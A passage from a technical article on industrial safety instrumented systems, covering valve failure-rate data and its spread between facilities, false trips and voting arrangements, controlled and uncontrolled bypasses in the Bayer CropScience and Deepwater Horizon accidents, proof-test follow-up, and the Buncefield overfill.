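Certificates can also contradict each other. In *Assumed 10 Demands Per Year*, Goble found two for the same solenoid valve, one with a rate of 0.188 dangerous failures per million hours and the other with 0.00046, about 400 times lower. The lower figure assumed ten demands a year. Goble, who works for exida, suspects that it came from a laboratory test that switched the valve repeatedly. Constant movement keeps a valve from sticking, and sticking is a main danger for a valve that stands still for months.

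Manufacturers' warranty records have a different bias. According to exida, manufacturers often classify returned devices as "customer abuse" or find no problem with them, and they don't know how many failed devices customers never return. For valve actuators, exida's *Getting Realistic Failure Rate Data Part 6* compares a failure rate of 0.21 per million hours at Dow's chemical plants with rates of 0.04 and 0.008 on certificates. The average of exida's own FMEDAs was 0.28.

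IEC 61508 lets manufacturers base SIL claims on a predictive analysis without later confirming the claims with field data. Control Global's *IEC 61508 Product Approvals* calls the resulting gap between analysis and performance "egregious and pervasive".

### The analysts' reply

exida argues that a properly calibrated FMEDA does agree with experience. Its average for several pressure transmitters was 0.502 failures per million hours, against 0.496 in Dow's records and 0.42 in OREDA. These rates cover failures of every kind, so the agreement does not test how well the method separates dangerous failures from safe ones. exida's *Explaining the Differences in Mechanical Failure Rates* reports a comparison of dangerous failures alone. After adjustments to make the two methods comparable, the average FMEDA predictions were slightly below OREDA's estimates, with two exceptions that were above them.

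In *Comparison of Valve Failure Rates Estimated from Field Failure Data*, Bukowski, Goble and Harris (2021) tested failure-rate predictions for specific valve models at single sites. They adjusted each prediction for the site's safety culture, which they graded from 0 to 4. Rates are per million hours.

| Valve | Failures | Million hours | 70% interval from the record | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
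| Soft-seat relief valve, earlier or later period with grade 1 | 1 | 3.7 | 0.18 to 0.91 | 0.23 |
| The same model, period with grade 2 | 0 | 5.5 | 0.03 to 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Hard-seat relief valve | 1 | 1.4 | 0.12 to 2.4 | 0.66 |
| Gate valve | 0 | 1.1 | 0.16 to 1.9 | 0.55 |

Every prediction lies inside its interval, which Bukowski and colleagues regard as strong support for the method. But each row contains at most one failure, and the intervals' upper limits are 5 to 20 times their lower limits. For the gate valve, a prediction three times as high or one-third as high would also have fallen inside the interval. The comparison could reveal an error of a factor of 400, like the one in the solenoid certificates, but not the smaller errors that determine whether the trip meets its target.

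The predicted failure rate for the same relief valve differs by a factor of 2.6 between grade 1 and grade 2 sites.

### One kind of valve at ten facilities

SINTEF's entry for shutdown valves covers 1,846 valves at ten facilities, with 92 million operating hours between 2006 and 2019. It counts a failure as dangerous if the valve does not close, closes too late or leaks more than allowed. The reviewers found 248 such failures that diagnostics had missed. The estimated failure rate of 2.3 has a 90% confidence interval of 2.1 to 2.6.

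The rates at the individual facilities span a far wider range than this interval. The table also gives the valve's PFDavg with yearly tests, and the PFDavg of the whole trip if the plant tests the valve quarterly and the other parts yearly.

| Facility | Hidden dangerous failures | Million hours | Rate | Valve, tested yearly | Trip, valve tested quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 20 | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10⁻³ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ |
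| R | 8 | 6.5 | 1.2 | 5.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ |
| S | 24 | 14 | 1.7 | 7.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.1 × 10⁻³ |
| E | 1 | 0.42 | 2.4 | 10.5 × 10⁻³ | 4.9 × 10⁻³ |
| C | 18 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 12.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.3 × 10⁻³ |
| U | 86 | 25 | 3.4 | 14.9 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻³ |
| O | 44 | 12 | 3.7 | 16.2 × 10⁻³ | 6.3 × 10⁻³ |
| D | 15 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 21.5 × 10⁻³ | 7.6 × 10⁻³ |
| B | 23 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 22.8 × 10⁻³ | 8.0 × 10⁻³ |
| T | 8 | 1.2 | 6.9 | 30.2 × 10⁻³ | 9.8 × 10⁻³ |

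With yearly tests, the valve alone would be in the SIL 2 band at facility A and in the SIL 1 band at facility T. With quarterly valve tests, the trip meets its target at the pooled failure rate but would miss it at six of the ten facilities.

Chance explains only some of the spread. Facility T's rate comes from only eight failures, and its 90% interval runs from about 3.3 to 12. But facility A's interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the two are far from overlapping. At the pooled rate, facility B would have had about 10 failures instead of 23, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

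The pooled interval doesn't show this scatter between facilities because it is calculated as if all the valves shared one failure rate. It measures only how precisely the data determine that rate. With more than 200 failures, the uncertainty is about 11% either way. Adding more facilities would narrow the interval further, even if their rates were just as scattered. A designer planning a new plant needs to know that plant's rate, which could be anything from about 1 to 7, judging by the ten facilities.

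The pooled figure also gives more weight to facilities with more operating hours, so A and S, which had low rates over many hours, pull it down. The unweighted average of the ten rates is 3.3.

### Reduced weight for unusual facilities

The estimate also depends on how much weight each facility gets. Ottermo and colleagues gave less weight to facilities with a disproportionate number of failures. They typically did this because one systematic cause kept recurring or because they were less confident in how the failures were classified. In this entry, they counted only a quarter of the 44 failures at facility O, which lowered the total from 248 to 215.

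If one design mistake disabled many valves at a single plant, counting every failure would make valves elsewhere seem less reliable than they are. *On the Importance of Using Realistic Data for Safety System Calculations* (2021) discusses how to treat such repeating failures, and distinguishes data for design from data for monitoring a plant in operation.

The method still seems to give too low a rate. It keeps all of facility O's 12 million hours but only 11 of its failures, a rate of 0.9, which is lower than at any facility in the table. Leaving out facility O would give a pooled rate of about 2.5, and counting all its failures would give 2.7. At 2.7, the trip with quarterly valve tests has a PFDavg of 5.2 × 10⁻³ and fails to meet its target. Other plants may also have their own recurring mistakes, which an average that excludes such mistakes would not reflect.

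### Why similar valves differ

Valve size explains part of the variation. Ottermo and colleagues found 1.7 hidden dangerous failures per million hours for valves of 1 to 3 inches, 3.0 for those of 3 to 18 inches, and 7.0 for larger ones. Gate valves failed more often than ball valves, with 3.3 failures per million hours compared with 2.1. However, the records included the size of only about 55% of the valves, and process fluids were classified too coarsely to give consistent results.

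The handbook therefore combines the observed rates with expert judgement in a table. The suggested values range from 1.2 for a small ball valve in clean service to 7.4 for a large gate valve in dirty or corrosive service. If the trip had a large gate valve in normal service, the suggested rate would be 3.7, and quarterly tests would not be enough.

*Modified Failure Rates for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a thesis from NTNU, links the failure rates of shutdown valves to their size, the fluid and how tightly they must seal. *Operational data-driven prediction for failure rates of equipment in safety instrumented systems* (2019) reviewed six Norwegian facilities and found that similar equipment failed in different ways and at different rates. It proposes statistical methods for identifying the causes and using them to predict failure rates.

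### What a confidence limit covers

IEC 61511 requires reliability data to be credible, traceable, documented, justified and based on field feedback from similar devices. SINTEF's entry is easy to trace and document because it lists the failures and hours for each facility. The plant still has to justify applying an average to its own valve, fluid and maintenance.

The standard's 70% upper confidence limit does not do this for the plant. For n failures in T hours, the limit is

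λ₇₀ = χ²(0.70; 2n + 2) ÷ 2T

where χ² is the value that a chi-square distribution with 2n + 2 degrees of freedom stays below 70% of the time. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, a record with n failures or fewer would occur 30% of the time.

With no failures, the limit is 1.2 ÷ T, so a designer cannot claim a rate of zero even from a perfect record. To claim 0.1 failures per million hours from such a record, the designer would need 12 million hours, or almost 1,400 years, of valve operation. The limit is 2.4 times the simple estimate of n ÷ T with one failure, 1.25 times with ten, and only 1.04 times with the 215 failures in SINTEF's entry.

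The limit therefore protects against small samples, but it gives almost no protection when a large sample comes from plants unlike the designer's own. Facility T's rate, for example, is three times the pooled estimate and far above that estimate's 70% limit.

### Does the rate stay constant?

Adding up operating hours treats 100 valves observed for one year as equivalent to ten valves observed for ten years. This is correct only if old valves fail as often as new ones. SINTEF's data cover less than six years per valve on average, so without the valves' ages, total hours cannot show whether the failure rate rises late in a 20-year life.

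The failure rate may also depend on how often a valve moves. Valve World's *Is the mode of operation a meaningful measure for mechanical components* explains that rarely used valves tend to fail from ageing, as metal corrodes and plastics degrade, whereas frequently used valves wear out. It also describes valves that plants "tested to death". The PFDavg formula does not include this effect. It gives a lower probability of failure for quarterly tests than for yearly tests because quarterly tests find failures sooner, but it uses the same failure rate for both.

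### Should the rate include systematic failures?

SINTEF's rate includes hidden dangerous failures from both random and systematic causes. According to Dearden, SINTEF estimated in its 2010 handbook that random hardware failures made up only 30% to 50% of the rate for sensors and valves. If that held for the trip's valve, 0.7 to 1.2 of its 2.3 failures per million hours would be random.

Schmitt-Pauksztat and Hablawetz, who work for Bayer and BASF, leave systematic failures out of their failure rate. They use a database run by NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries. Its members recorded 1,392 failures of valves and their attached parts in 1.47 billion hours between 2017 and 2019. Schmitt-Pauksztat and Hablawetz count 72 of these as dangerous, undetected and random, which gives a rate below 0.1 per million hours even at a 90% confidence limit. They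 conclude that a plant can usually omit the valve from its calculation and should concentrate on preventing systematic failures.

One argument is that PFDavg is calculated as if failures were spread evenly over time, but systematic failures are not. Better design and maintenance can also eliminate systematic failures, whereas a plant can only prepare for random ones.

They classify corrosion, mechanical blockage and effects of the process fluid as systematic, though these are common reasons for a valve to stick. Dearden replies that failures from these causes can still occur at random times, and that proof tests reveal them. A company that tolerates one fatal rupture in 100,000 years presumably means that limit to include ruptures caused by corroded valves. Unless the plant has evidence that it prevents these failures, using the lower rate improves the calculated result without making the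 plant safer.

Classification also cannot explain the whole gap between the two databases. All 1,392 failures in the chemical plants, including safe ones, amount to 0.95 per million hours, less than half of SINTEF's rate for hidden dangerous failures alone. The rest of the gap must come from differences in equipment, service conditions or how completely the plants report failures. A chemical plant that used the offshore rate might test its valves more often than necessary, while an offshore plant that used the chemical rate and tested yearly could have a trip whose probability of failure is two and a half times the allowed value.

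## What do false trips and bypasses cost?

Valves sometimes close when nothing is wrong. SINTEF's offshore records give 2.0 of these safe failures per million hours. That is close to the rate of 2.3 per million hours for hidden dangerous failures, in which a valve stays open when it should close. A false closure stops production, and a crew that has seen many of them may switch the protection off.

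### Why fail-safe designs trip falsely

Compressed air holds the high-pressure trip's valve open, and the logic solver closes it by cutting power to the solenoid. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes a similar trip in which the command to close is often an "off" signal. A broken wire, a blown fuse or a burst air hose therefore closes the valve just as a command would. If the valve needed power to close, these faults would not stop production, but a power cut would leave the vessel unprotected. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) describes false trips as a side effect of fail-safe design.

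Failed hardware is only one cause of false trips. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, also count false demands, in which sensors respond to something other than the hazard, such as when sunlight or a welding flame sets off a fire detector. People cause false trips too, for instance when a technician pressurises the wrong transmitter during a test. Loss of a shared supply, such as instrument air, can close many valves at once, and one false trip may upset the process enough to set off others.

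Some false trips depend on how the logic solver responds when a self-test finds a fault. The trip's transmitter has 0.8 detected dangerous failures per million hours. If the logic solver closes the valve each time a self-test finds one, this adds a false trip about every 143 years. If it only raises an alarm, and a technician repairs the transmitter within eight hours, these faults add 6 × 10⁻⁶ to the trip's PFDavg, so closing the valve at once would gain little. If repairs took three months, the same faults would add 1.8 × 10⁻³, and closing the valve at once would gain far more.

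### False trips and voting

A single valve with 2.0 safe failures per million hours closes falsely 0.0175 times a year, or about once in 57 years. Two valves in one pipe double the rate to 0.035 a year, or about once in 29 years, because either valve can stop the gas. Lundteigen and Rausand often treat false trips as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. The chance of at least one false closure over a 20-year life is then 1 − e^(−0.035 × 20), or about 50%.

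The second valve therefore doubles the false trips from valves but cuts the valves' PFDavg by a factor of 11. In general, an MooN group fails dangerously if N − M + 1 channels do not respond, and it trips falsely if M channels send a false signal.

The table applies this to the pressure transmitters, tested yearly. It uses illustrative figures of one false high-pressure signal per million hours from each transmitter and a β of 10% for both false signals and dangerous failures. λS is the rate of false signals, and r is the time needed to repair a transmitter.

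| Voting | Failures needed to disable the function | False signals needed to trip it | PFDavg | Formula for false trips | False trips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | λS | 0.009 |
| 1oo2 | 2 | 1 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2·λS | 0.018 |
| 2oo2 | 1 | 2 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 2·((1 − β)·λS)²·r + β·λS | 0.0009 |
| 2oo3 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6·((1 − β)·λS)²·r + β·λS | 0.0009 |

With 2oo3 voting, two unrelated false signals cause a trip only if the second arrives before someone has repaired the first transmitter. If repairs take eight hours, that happens about once in three million years, so almost all the remaining false trips come from shared causes.

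2oo3 is the usual compromise because its PFDavg is nearly as low as that of 1oo2 and it trips falsely as rarely as 2oo2. SINTEF's method doubles the shared part for 2oo3, but 2oo3 is still about five times better than a single transmitter in both respects. The plant has to pay for the extra transmitters and promptly repair any that give false signals, because while one is stuck at a high reading, one more false signal will trip the function.

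The shared part is less certain for false signals than for dangerous failures. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that the IEC checklist for β may not suit false trips, because the causes can differ. For example, a stuck actuator can keep a valve from closing but can't make it close too early. The valves in the example can't use 2oo3 voting, because closing any one valve in a single pipe stops the gas.

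### The price of a false trip

A SIL sets no limit on false trips, and the failures that cause them even improve a design's safe failure fraction. IEC 61511 requires companies to estimate the rate of false trips and consider it when choosing a design, but Lundteigen and Rausand note that it gives no guidance on how to do so. According to The Petro Solutions' *What is the Spurious Trip?*, the specification must also state a maximum false trip rate for each function.

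One proposal for setting such a maximum is the spurious trip level (STL), which has tenfold steps like those of the SIL. A function at level 1 has a 1% to 10% probability of tripping falsely, one at level 2 has a 0.1% to 1% probability, and there is no highest level. An example scale assigns level 1 to functions whose false trips cost €100,000 to €500,000 each, level 3 to those costing €1 million to €5 million, and level 6 to those costing €20 million to €50 million. Companies are meant to adapt these cost classes, which are not measured losses. The IEC standards do not include STLs.

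If the probability covers one year, the two valves in the example are at level 1. Level 3 would require fewer than 0.001 false trips a year, but one of these valves alone causes 17 times that many.

False trips also affect the choice between adding a second valve and testing a single valve more often. At €1 million per false trip, the second valve adds an expected cost of €17,500 a year. Testing a single valve quarterly instead of yearly adds three planned closures a year, so it would be cheaper only if each extra closure cost less than about €5,800. Including the price and upkeep of the second valve would raise that threshold.

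A false trip can also endanger people. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) mentions stress on equipment and hazards while the plant restores the system. The two valves in the high-pressure trip cause 0.035 false trips a year. If one in 3,500 of the restarts that follow killed somebody, restarts would cause 10⁻⁵ fatal accidents a year, as many as the company tolerates from ruptures. The LOPA for the vessel leaves out the risk of death during restarts.

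Sometimes a shutdown creates a hazard. The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, which exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, used its engines to stay above the well. According to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Mobile Offshore Drilling Units* (2012), 13 of the rig's 27 combustible gas detectors triggered automatic responses, such as stopping fans and cutting power to the affected area. The engine-room detectors only raised an alarm. A crew member had to confirm the gas before acting, because stopping the engines could let the rig drift and force an emergency disconnection from the well. That design avoided false engine shutdowns but made protection depend on a quick human decision.

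### Legitimate bypasses and their controls

A bypass deliberately suspends a safety function, and plants often need one. Testing the pressure transmitter by applying pressure to it would close the valve unless the plant had first bypassed the trip or stopped the process. Repairs create the same problem. Plants also commonly need a bypass at start-up. For example, a trip that closes an inlet on low pressure would keep an empty vessel from filling, so the plant has to suspend the trip until the pressure rises.

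A well-controlled bypass starts with a written permit that lists the function, the reason and the person who approved it. A time limit forces someone to renew the approval or restore the function. An alarm or a display in the control room shows each new shift that the protection is off. The plant also needs a compensating measure, such as an operator who watches the pressure and can close the inlet by hand.

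The compensating measure has to be independent of the other safeguards. The LOPA for the vessel already assumes that operators handle nine in ten high-pressure alarms. If the same operators watch the same gauge during a bypass, the plant cannot count their response a second time.

### Forty-four hours a year

*On industrial practices and use of the PDS method* (Lundteigen, 2016) gives the unavailability caused by a test as t/τ, where t is the time the function is out of service in each test interval τ. The same ratio applies to any bypass of the whole function while the process runs. A bypass adds no unavailability if the process is stopped first.

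The high-pressure trip's target of 5 × 10⁻³ allows it to be unavailable for 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year. A plant that bypassed the trip for 44 hours a year would use the entire failure budget, even if no component failed.

Component failures already use most of that time. The design with one valve tested quarterly has a PFDavg of 4.8 × 10⁻³, which leaves less than two hours a year for bypasses. The design with two valves tested yearly has a PFDavg of 3.2 × 10⁻³, which leaves about 16 hours a year. A single two-week bypass in 20 years averages about 17 hours a year, slightly more than the 16 hours available.

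These figures are valid only if demands are as likely during a bypass as at any other time. If the pressure control fails ten times as often during start-up, 4.4 hours of bypass at start-up carry as much risk as 44 hours of bypass during normal operation.

Testing uses much less of the failure budget when transmitters are redundant. Suppose the plant has three transmitters and bypasses one for 44 hours a year, during which a trip requires a signal from both of the others. The trip's PFDavg then rises by about 2 × 10⁻⁵, less than 1% of the target. Bypassing the logic solver's output to the valve would suspend the whole function, so all 44 hours would count against the budget.

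Reliability calculations often leave out bypasses. Lundteigen asks why analysts should deliberately exclude known contributions to unavailability when the plant wants to meet its target in operation. Hauge and colleagues argue for keeping known downtime separate, but their argument holds only while the people on shift know that the function is off.

### How false trips lead to bypasses

Operators can have good reason to doubt even a reliable trip. According to the vessel's LOPA, the trip faces a real demand about once in 100 years. Its two valves alone close falsely about once in 29 years, so more than three-quarters of the trip's activations would be false. On a site with 100 such functions, operators would see three or four false trips and one real one each year.

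An operator who assumes a trip is false will usually be right. Lundteigen and Rausand list loss of confidence in the safety system among the effects of false alarms. A bypass then looks attractive because it helps immediately and does harm only if a real demand occurs. Two accident investigations document bypassed protection in detail, but they can't show how common the practice is.

### Bypassed interlocks at Bayer CropScience

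In August 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, during a restart after a long outage. Two workers died, and the authorities advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) explains that the vessel broke down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in hot solvent. Because this reaction releases heat, operators had to add solvent, circulate it and heat it to 135 °C before feeding in any methomyl. Interlocks were meant to keep the feed valve shut until these steps were done.

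On the day of the explosion, operators fed methomyl into a nearly empty, unheated vessel. They had bypassed the minimum-temperature interlock, and programmers had left the minimum-flow interlock bypassed. The vessel's cooler could handle an average methomyl concentration of about 0.5%, but investigators estimated that the concentration reached at least 40%. The reaction ran out of control and overwhelmed the relief system.

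The Chemical Safety Board calls these two interlocks the most important protection against too much methomyl. Bypassing them also defeated the relief system, because its designers had assumed the interlocks were active. The two apparently separate layers of protection therefore both depended on the interlocks.

The documented reason for the temperature bypass was an inadequate heater, not false trips. More than one operator told investigators that the heater could reach only about 130 °C. Some operators had therefore become used to bypassing the interlock when the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the target and letting the reaction supply the remaining heat. This had worked when they first partly filled the vessel with hot solvent.

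False trips may have contributed to another bypass during the same restart. A faulty relay shut down the centrifuges, which separate methomyl crystals from solvent, whenever operators ran both at once. The centrifuges also kept stopping on high liquid level, and operators believed the two problems were linked. They bypassed the high-level trip and ran the centrifuges by hand. The liquid level really was high, however, because methomyl that should have crystallised was still dissolved. The investigation documents the relay fault, the operators' belief and the bypass, but the idea that the relay's false trips made the genuine ones easier to dismiss is an inference.

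Changing the interlocks at the plant required a password that the operators did not have, but supervisors commonly left their accounts logged in so that operators could bypass systems they found troublesome during start-up. After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner, investigators had recommended stricter handling of nuisance alarms and better procedures for temporary bypasses. After the 2008 explosion, the Chemical Safety Board told Bayer to examine the risk of intentional bypassing in every hazard analysis.

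### The inhibited alarm on Deepwater Horizon

Evidence from Deepwater Horizon links false alarms to disabled protection more directly, but much of it comes from one witness. A blowout in April 2010 released gas onto the rig, and 11 people died in the explosions and fire. Three months later, Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the general alarm was "inhibited". Claims Journal (2010) quotes him as saying managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning.

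The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) repeats his account that inhibiting certain gas detectors was standard practice. An inhibited detector still reported gas to the control panel but did not sound an alarm. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* defends the arrangement on the grounds that the bridge could still see the warning and that welding smoke or shower steam can set off a detector.

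WBUR's *Worker* (2010) reports that Williams was given this explanation when he asked about the settings in 2009, so he knew the motive only secondhand. Transocean, the rig's owner, said that a person on the bridge controlled the general alarm to keep it from sounding unnecessarily. It also produced part of an April 2010 inspection report that found no inhibited gas detectors except those being serviced. The two sides disagreed about the detectors, but both gave avoiding unnecessary alarms as a reason for how the crew managed the general alarm.

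The effect of inhibiting the alarm is also uncertain. Williams said that a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion. The bridge received several gas alarms, but nobody there shut down the engines, and the Coast Guard found that the crew had no training or procedure for deciding when to do so. The bridge sounded the general alarm only after two explosions. An earlier alarm might have given people more warning, but the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council judged ignition "all but inevitable" once so much gas had reached the rig.

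The Coast Guard also describes a bypassed shutdown system that should have cut electrical power if ventilation safeguards failed and gas might enter an enclosed area. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reports Williams's testimony that he had restored automatic operation and that a supervisor reprimanded him for it. He said the supervisor told him that the system had been in bypass for five years and that the entire fleet did the same. Both claims rest on Williams's memory of one remark, and neither source gives false trips as the reason for the bypass.

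If the five-year figure is right, the bypass alone would make a function unavailable for a quarter of a 20-year life. Its risk reduction factor over that life could be no higher than 4, while SIL 1 requires at least 10.

An audit for BP in September 2009 found a fire and gas panel on the rig's drill floor showing several faults and an active override. According to the Coast Guard, these made the detection system inoperable, and neither the driller nor the assistant driller on duty knew about them.

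## Do installed safety functions meet their targets?

If the high-pressure trip just meets its target, the vessel will rupture about once in 20,000 years, so no plant can check whether the trip meets its target by waiting for accidents. Operators instead count hidden failures of individual parts, which are common enough to observe when a site has many similar parts, and compare the count with the number assumed in the design.

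### Counting hidden failures

Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, a SINTEF guideline, convert the design failure rate into a target for the plant:

expected failures = number of components × hours in operation × λDU

A site with 50 shutdown valves accumulates 438,000 valve-hours a year. At 2.3 hidden dangerous failures per million hours, it should have about one such failure a year. The count includes failures found during proof tests, real demands and normal operation, for example when an operator closes a valve for some other reason and it sticks. The target is the same for yearly and quarterly testing, provided every valve has to operate at least once in the period.

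Some Norwegian oil companies have instead tracked the failure fraction, which is the number of failures divided by the number of tests. Hauge and Lundteigen advise great care with this measure because it depends on the test interval. For valves with the same failure rate, about 2% of yearly tests would find a failure, but only 0.5% of quarterly tests would.

Either measure is only as accurate as the failure reports it is based on. Technicians have to record how they found each failure, because a failure revealed by a self-test was not hidden. Ottermo (2023), in *New knowledge and specifications for a safe and more efficient process sector*, writes that monitoring still takes considerable manual effort because people have to extract and interpret data from several systems.

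### A year with three failures

Suppose the 50 valves have three hidden dangerous failures in their first year. This could be bad luck, because even if the true rate is 2.3 per million hours, three or more failures will occur in about one year out of 12. The year's record alone gives a rate of 3 ÷ 438,000 hours, or 6.8 per million hours, but an estimate from so few failures is unstable.

A Bayesian update combines the new record with the design rate, which it treats as if it came from earlier observations:

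updated rate = (γ + x) ÷ (α + t)

Here x is the number of failures in t hours of operation, and the design rate counts as γ failures in α hours. To find γ and α, the plant chooses a second, more pessimistic rate, λCE. The further this lies from the design rate λ, the less weight the design rate gets:

α = λ ÷ (λCE − λ)²  and  γ = α × λ

By default, λCE is twice the design rate. For the valves, this gives γ = 1 and α = 435,000 hours, so the design rate carries about as much weight as one year of the plant's own experience. The updated rate is (1 + 3) ÷ (435,000 + 438,000), or 4.6 per million hours.

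The result depends heavily on that weight. If the plant gave full weight to SINTEF's pooled record, with its 215 failures in 92 million hours, the three new failures would raise the rate by only about 1%. Giving the record full weight would be a mistake, because the rates at its ten facilities ranged from 1.1 to 6.9.

The choice of failure rate also affects whether the trip meets its target. With two valves tested yearly and a β of 8%, the trip's PFDavg rises from 3.2 × 10⁻³ to 4.3 × 10⁻³ at the updated rate, which is still within the target. At 6.8 failures per million hours, it would be 5.7 × 10⁻³ and miss the target.

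Vatn (2024) is more cautious in *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data*. He chooses a failure rate high enough that the true rate has only about a 30% chance of exceeding it. He also multiplies the weight of older evidence by 0.9 at each update, because components may deteriorate and the plant may have removed earlier causes of failure. With the same design rate and weight, his method gives 5.4 failures per million hours for the 50 valves. The trip would then narrowly pass, at 4.8 × 10⁻³.

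### When the test interval changes

Hauge and Lundteigen require a plant to halve its test interval only if the failure rate from its own records is more than twice the design rate and the entire 90% confidence interval lies above the design rate. With three failures, the confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 17.7 per million hours. This includes the design rate of 2.3, so the plant would not have to halve its test interval. A fourth failure would raise the lower end to 3.1, and the plant would have to test every six months instead of every year.

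A more flexible rule in the same guideline allows smaller changes. It multiplies the current interval by the design rate and divides by the updated rate, then rounds the result towards the current interval, to 1, 3, 6, 9, 12, 18, 24 or 36 months. Halving or doubling the interval still requires the confidence test. The table shows the flexible rule applied to the 50 valves after one year.

| Hidden failures in the year | Chance of this if the design rate is right | Updated rate per million hours | New test interval |
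|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1.1 | 18 months |
| 1 | 37% | 2.3 | 12 months |
| 2 | 19% | 3.4 | 9 months |
| 3 | 6% | 4.6 | 9 months |
| 4 | 2% | 5.7 | 6 months |

After three failures, the plant would therefore test every nine months. But the flexible rule reacts too strongly to a single year. Even if the design rate were exactly right, the interval would change more than 60% of the time, and it would grow to 18 months after a year without failures, which is quite likely. Hauge and Lundteigen suggest recalculating about every three years, using all the relevant data since the start of operation. Frequent failures can still justify acting sooner, and a second year with three failures would be enough to halve the interval.

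They also warn against changing the test interval based on the failure count alone. If sand damaged all three valves, more frequent tests would find the damage sooner but not prevent it, so the plant should deal with the sand. A low count can also mislead if technicians misclassified failures or the test could not reveal them.

SINTEF has revised the guideline since 2008, most recently in *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Håbrekke, Hauge and Lundteigen, 2023). *New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals* (SINTEF and NTNU, 2020) also uses Bayesian updating, and it offers two ways to judge the test interval. The first compares failure rates, and the second compares the PFD from experience with the PFD budget. The second takes account of any margin in the design, such as the one in the two-valve trip.

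### Test results from Norwegian platforms

Norway's offshore regulator collects proof test results from every company that operates production facilities on the Norwegian shelf and publishes them in its annual risk survey, RNNP. The table shows the failure fractions from Havtil (2026) beside the industry's own norms. Each figure is an average across facilities, and the long-run averages begin in 2005 or 2007.

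| Equipment | 2025 | Long-run average | Industry norm | Facilities outside the norm in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% | 3 of 73 |
| Gas detectors | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1% | 10 of 73 |
| Riser emergency shutdown valves | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1% | 9 of 70 |
| Wing and master valves on wells | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2% | 7 of 84 |
| Downhole safety valves | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2% | 26 of 85 |
| Blowdown valves | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1% | 20 of 65 |
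| Pressure safety valves | 2.5% | 2.3% | 4% | 14 of 71 |
| Deluge valves for firewater | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1% | 12 of 73 |
| Fire pump start | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 8 of 61 |

Six of the nine kinds of equipment met their norm in 2025. The three that missed it were riser shutdown valves (which isolate a platform from its pipelines), blowdown valves (which release gas in an emergency) and deluge valves. Riser and blowdown valves did better than their long-run averages.

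The norms apply to types of equipment, so meeting one does not show that a complete safety function meets its SIL. However, the probability of failure just before a test is twice the PFDavg, so if the tests are regular and reveal every failure, a failure fraction of 1.6% suggests a PFDavg of about 0.8% (8 × 10⁻³) for a single riser valve. A trip with a target of 5 × 10⁻³ therefore could not rely on one such valve.

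One year's results from a single facility are weak evidence of its performance. The average facility tested its riser valves 19 times in 2025, so a single failure would give it a failure rate of about 5%, against a norm of 1%. Nine facilities exceeded the norm that year, but 33 exceeded it on their long-run averages. Havtil also reports large differences between facilities for several kinds of equipment.

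The regulator suggests that the improvement in many barriers may reflect greater awareness of their quality and of testing. But the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed facilities, measured in hours, nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, and several facilities fell behind their own schedules for safety-critical work. If a yearly valve test is six months late, the valve's PFDavg for that interval rises by half. In Havtil's survey of workers, more than 40% believed inadequate maintenance had made their workplace less safe.

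The failure fractions count only failures that the tests could reveal and the companies reported. A safety device can pass its test and still be unable to work afterwards, as happened at Buncefield.

### The Buncefield overfill

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. Control room staff relied on the tank's level gauge to know when to stop the delivery. At about three in the morning the gauge stuck at roughly two-thirds full while the tank continued to fill. The high-level alarms used the same gauge, so none sounded.

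The tank also had an independent high-level switch, which was supposed to sound an alarm and close the inlet valves if the petrol rose too far, but it did neither. By about 5:40 petrol was pouring out of the top of the tank, and more than 250,000 litres escaped. The vapour exploded at 6:01, injuring 43 people, and the fire burned for days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday.

British regulators reported in *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011) that the gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its top position and letting it settle again. They did not always log the fault, and the maintenance contractor never found the cause.

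The high-level switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in its working position after each test. Without the padlock, the lever could drop and disable the switch. According to the investigators, the people who installed and operated the switch did not fully understand how it worked or why the padlock mattered, and they left it effectively inoperable after testing. The investigators concluded that the way the switch was designed, installed and maintained had given a false sense of security.

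A PFDavg calculation for the switch would cover failures such as a seized mechanism or a corroded contact, and might give 0.01 for a known failure rate and test interval. It would not cover a lever that nobody had locked. With the lever unlocked, the switch cannot respond to any demand, so its probability of failure is 1.

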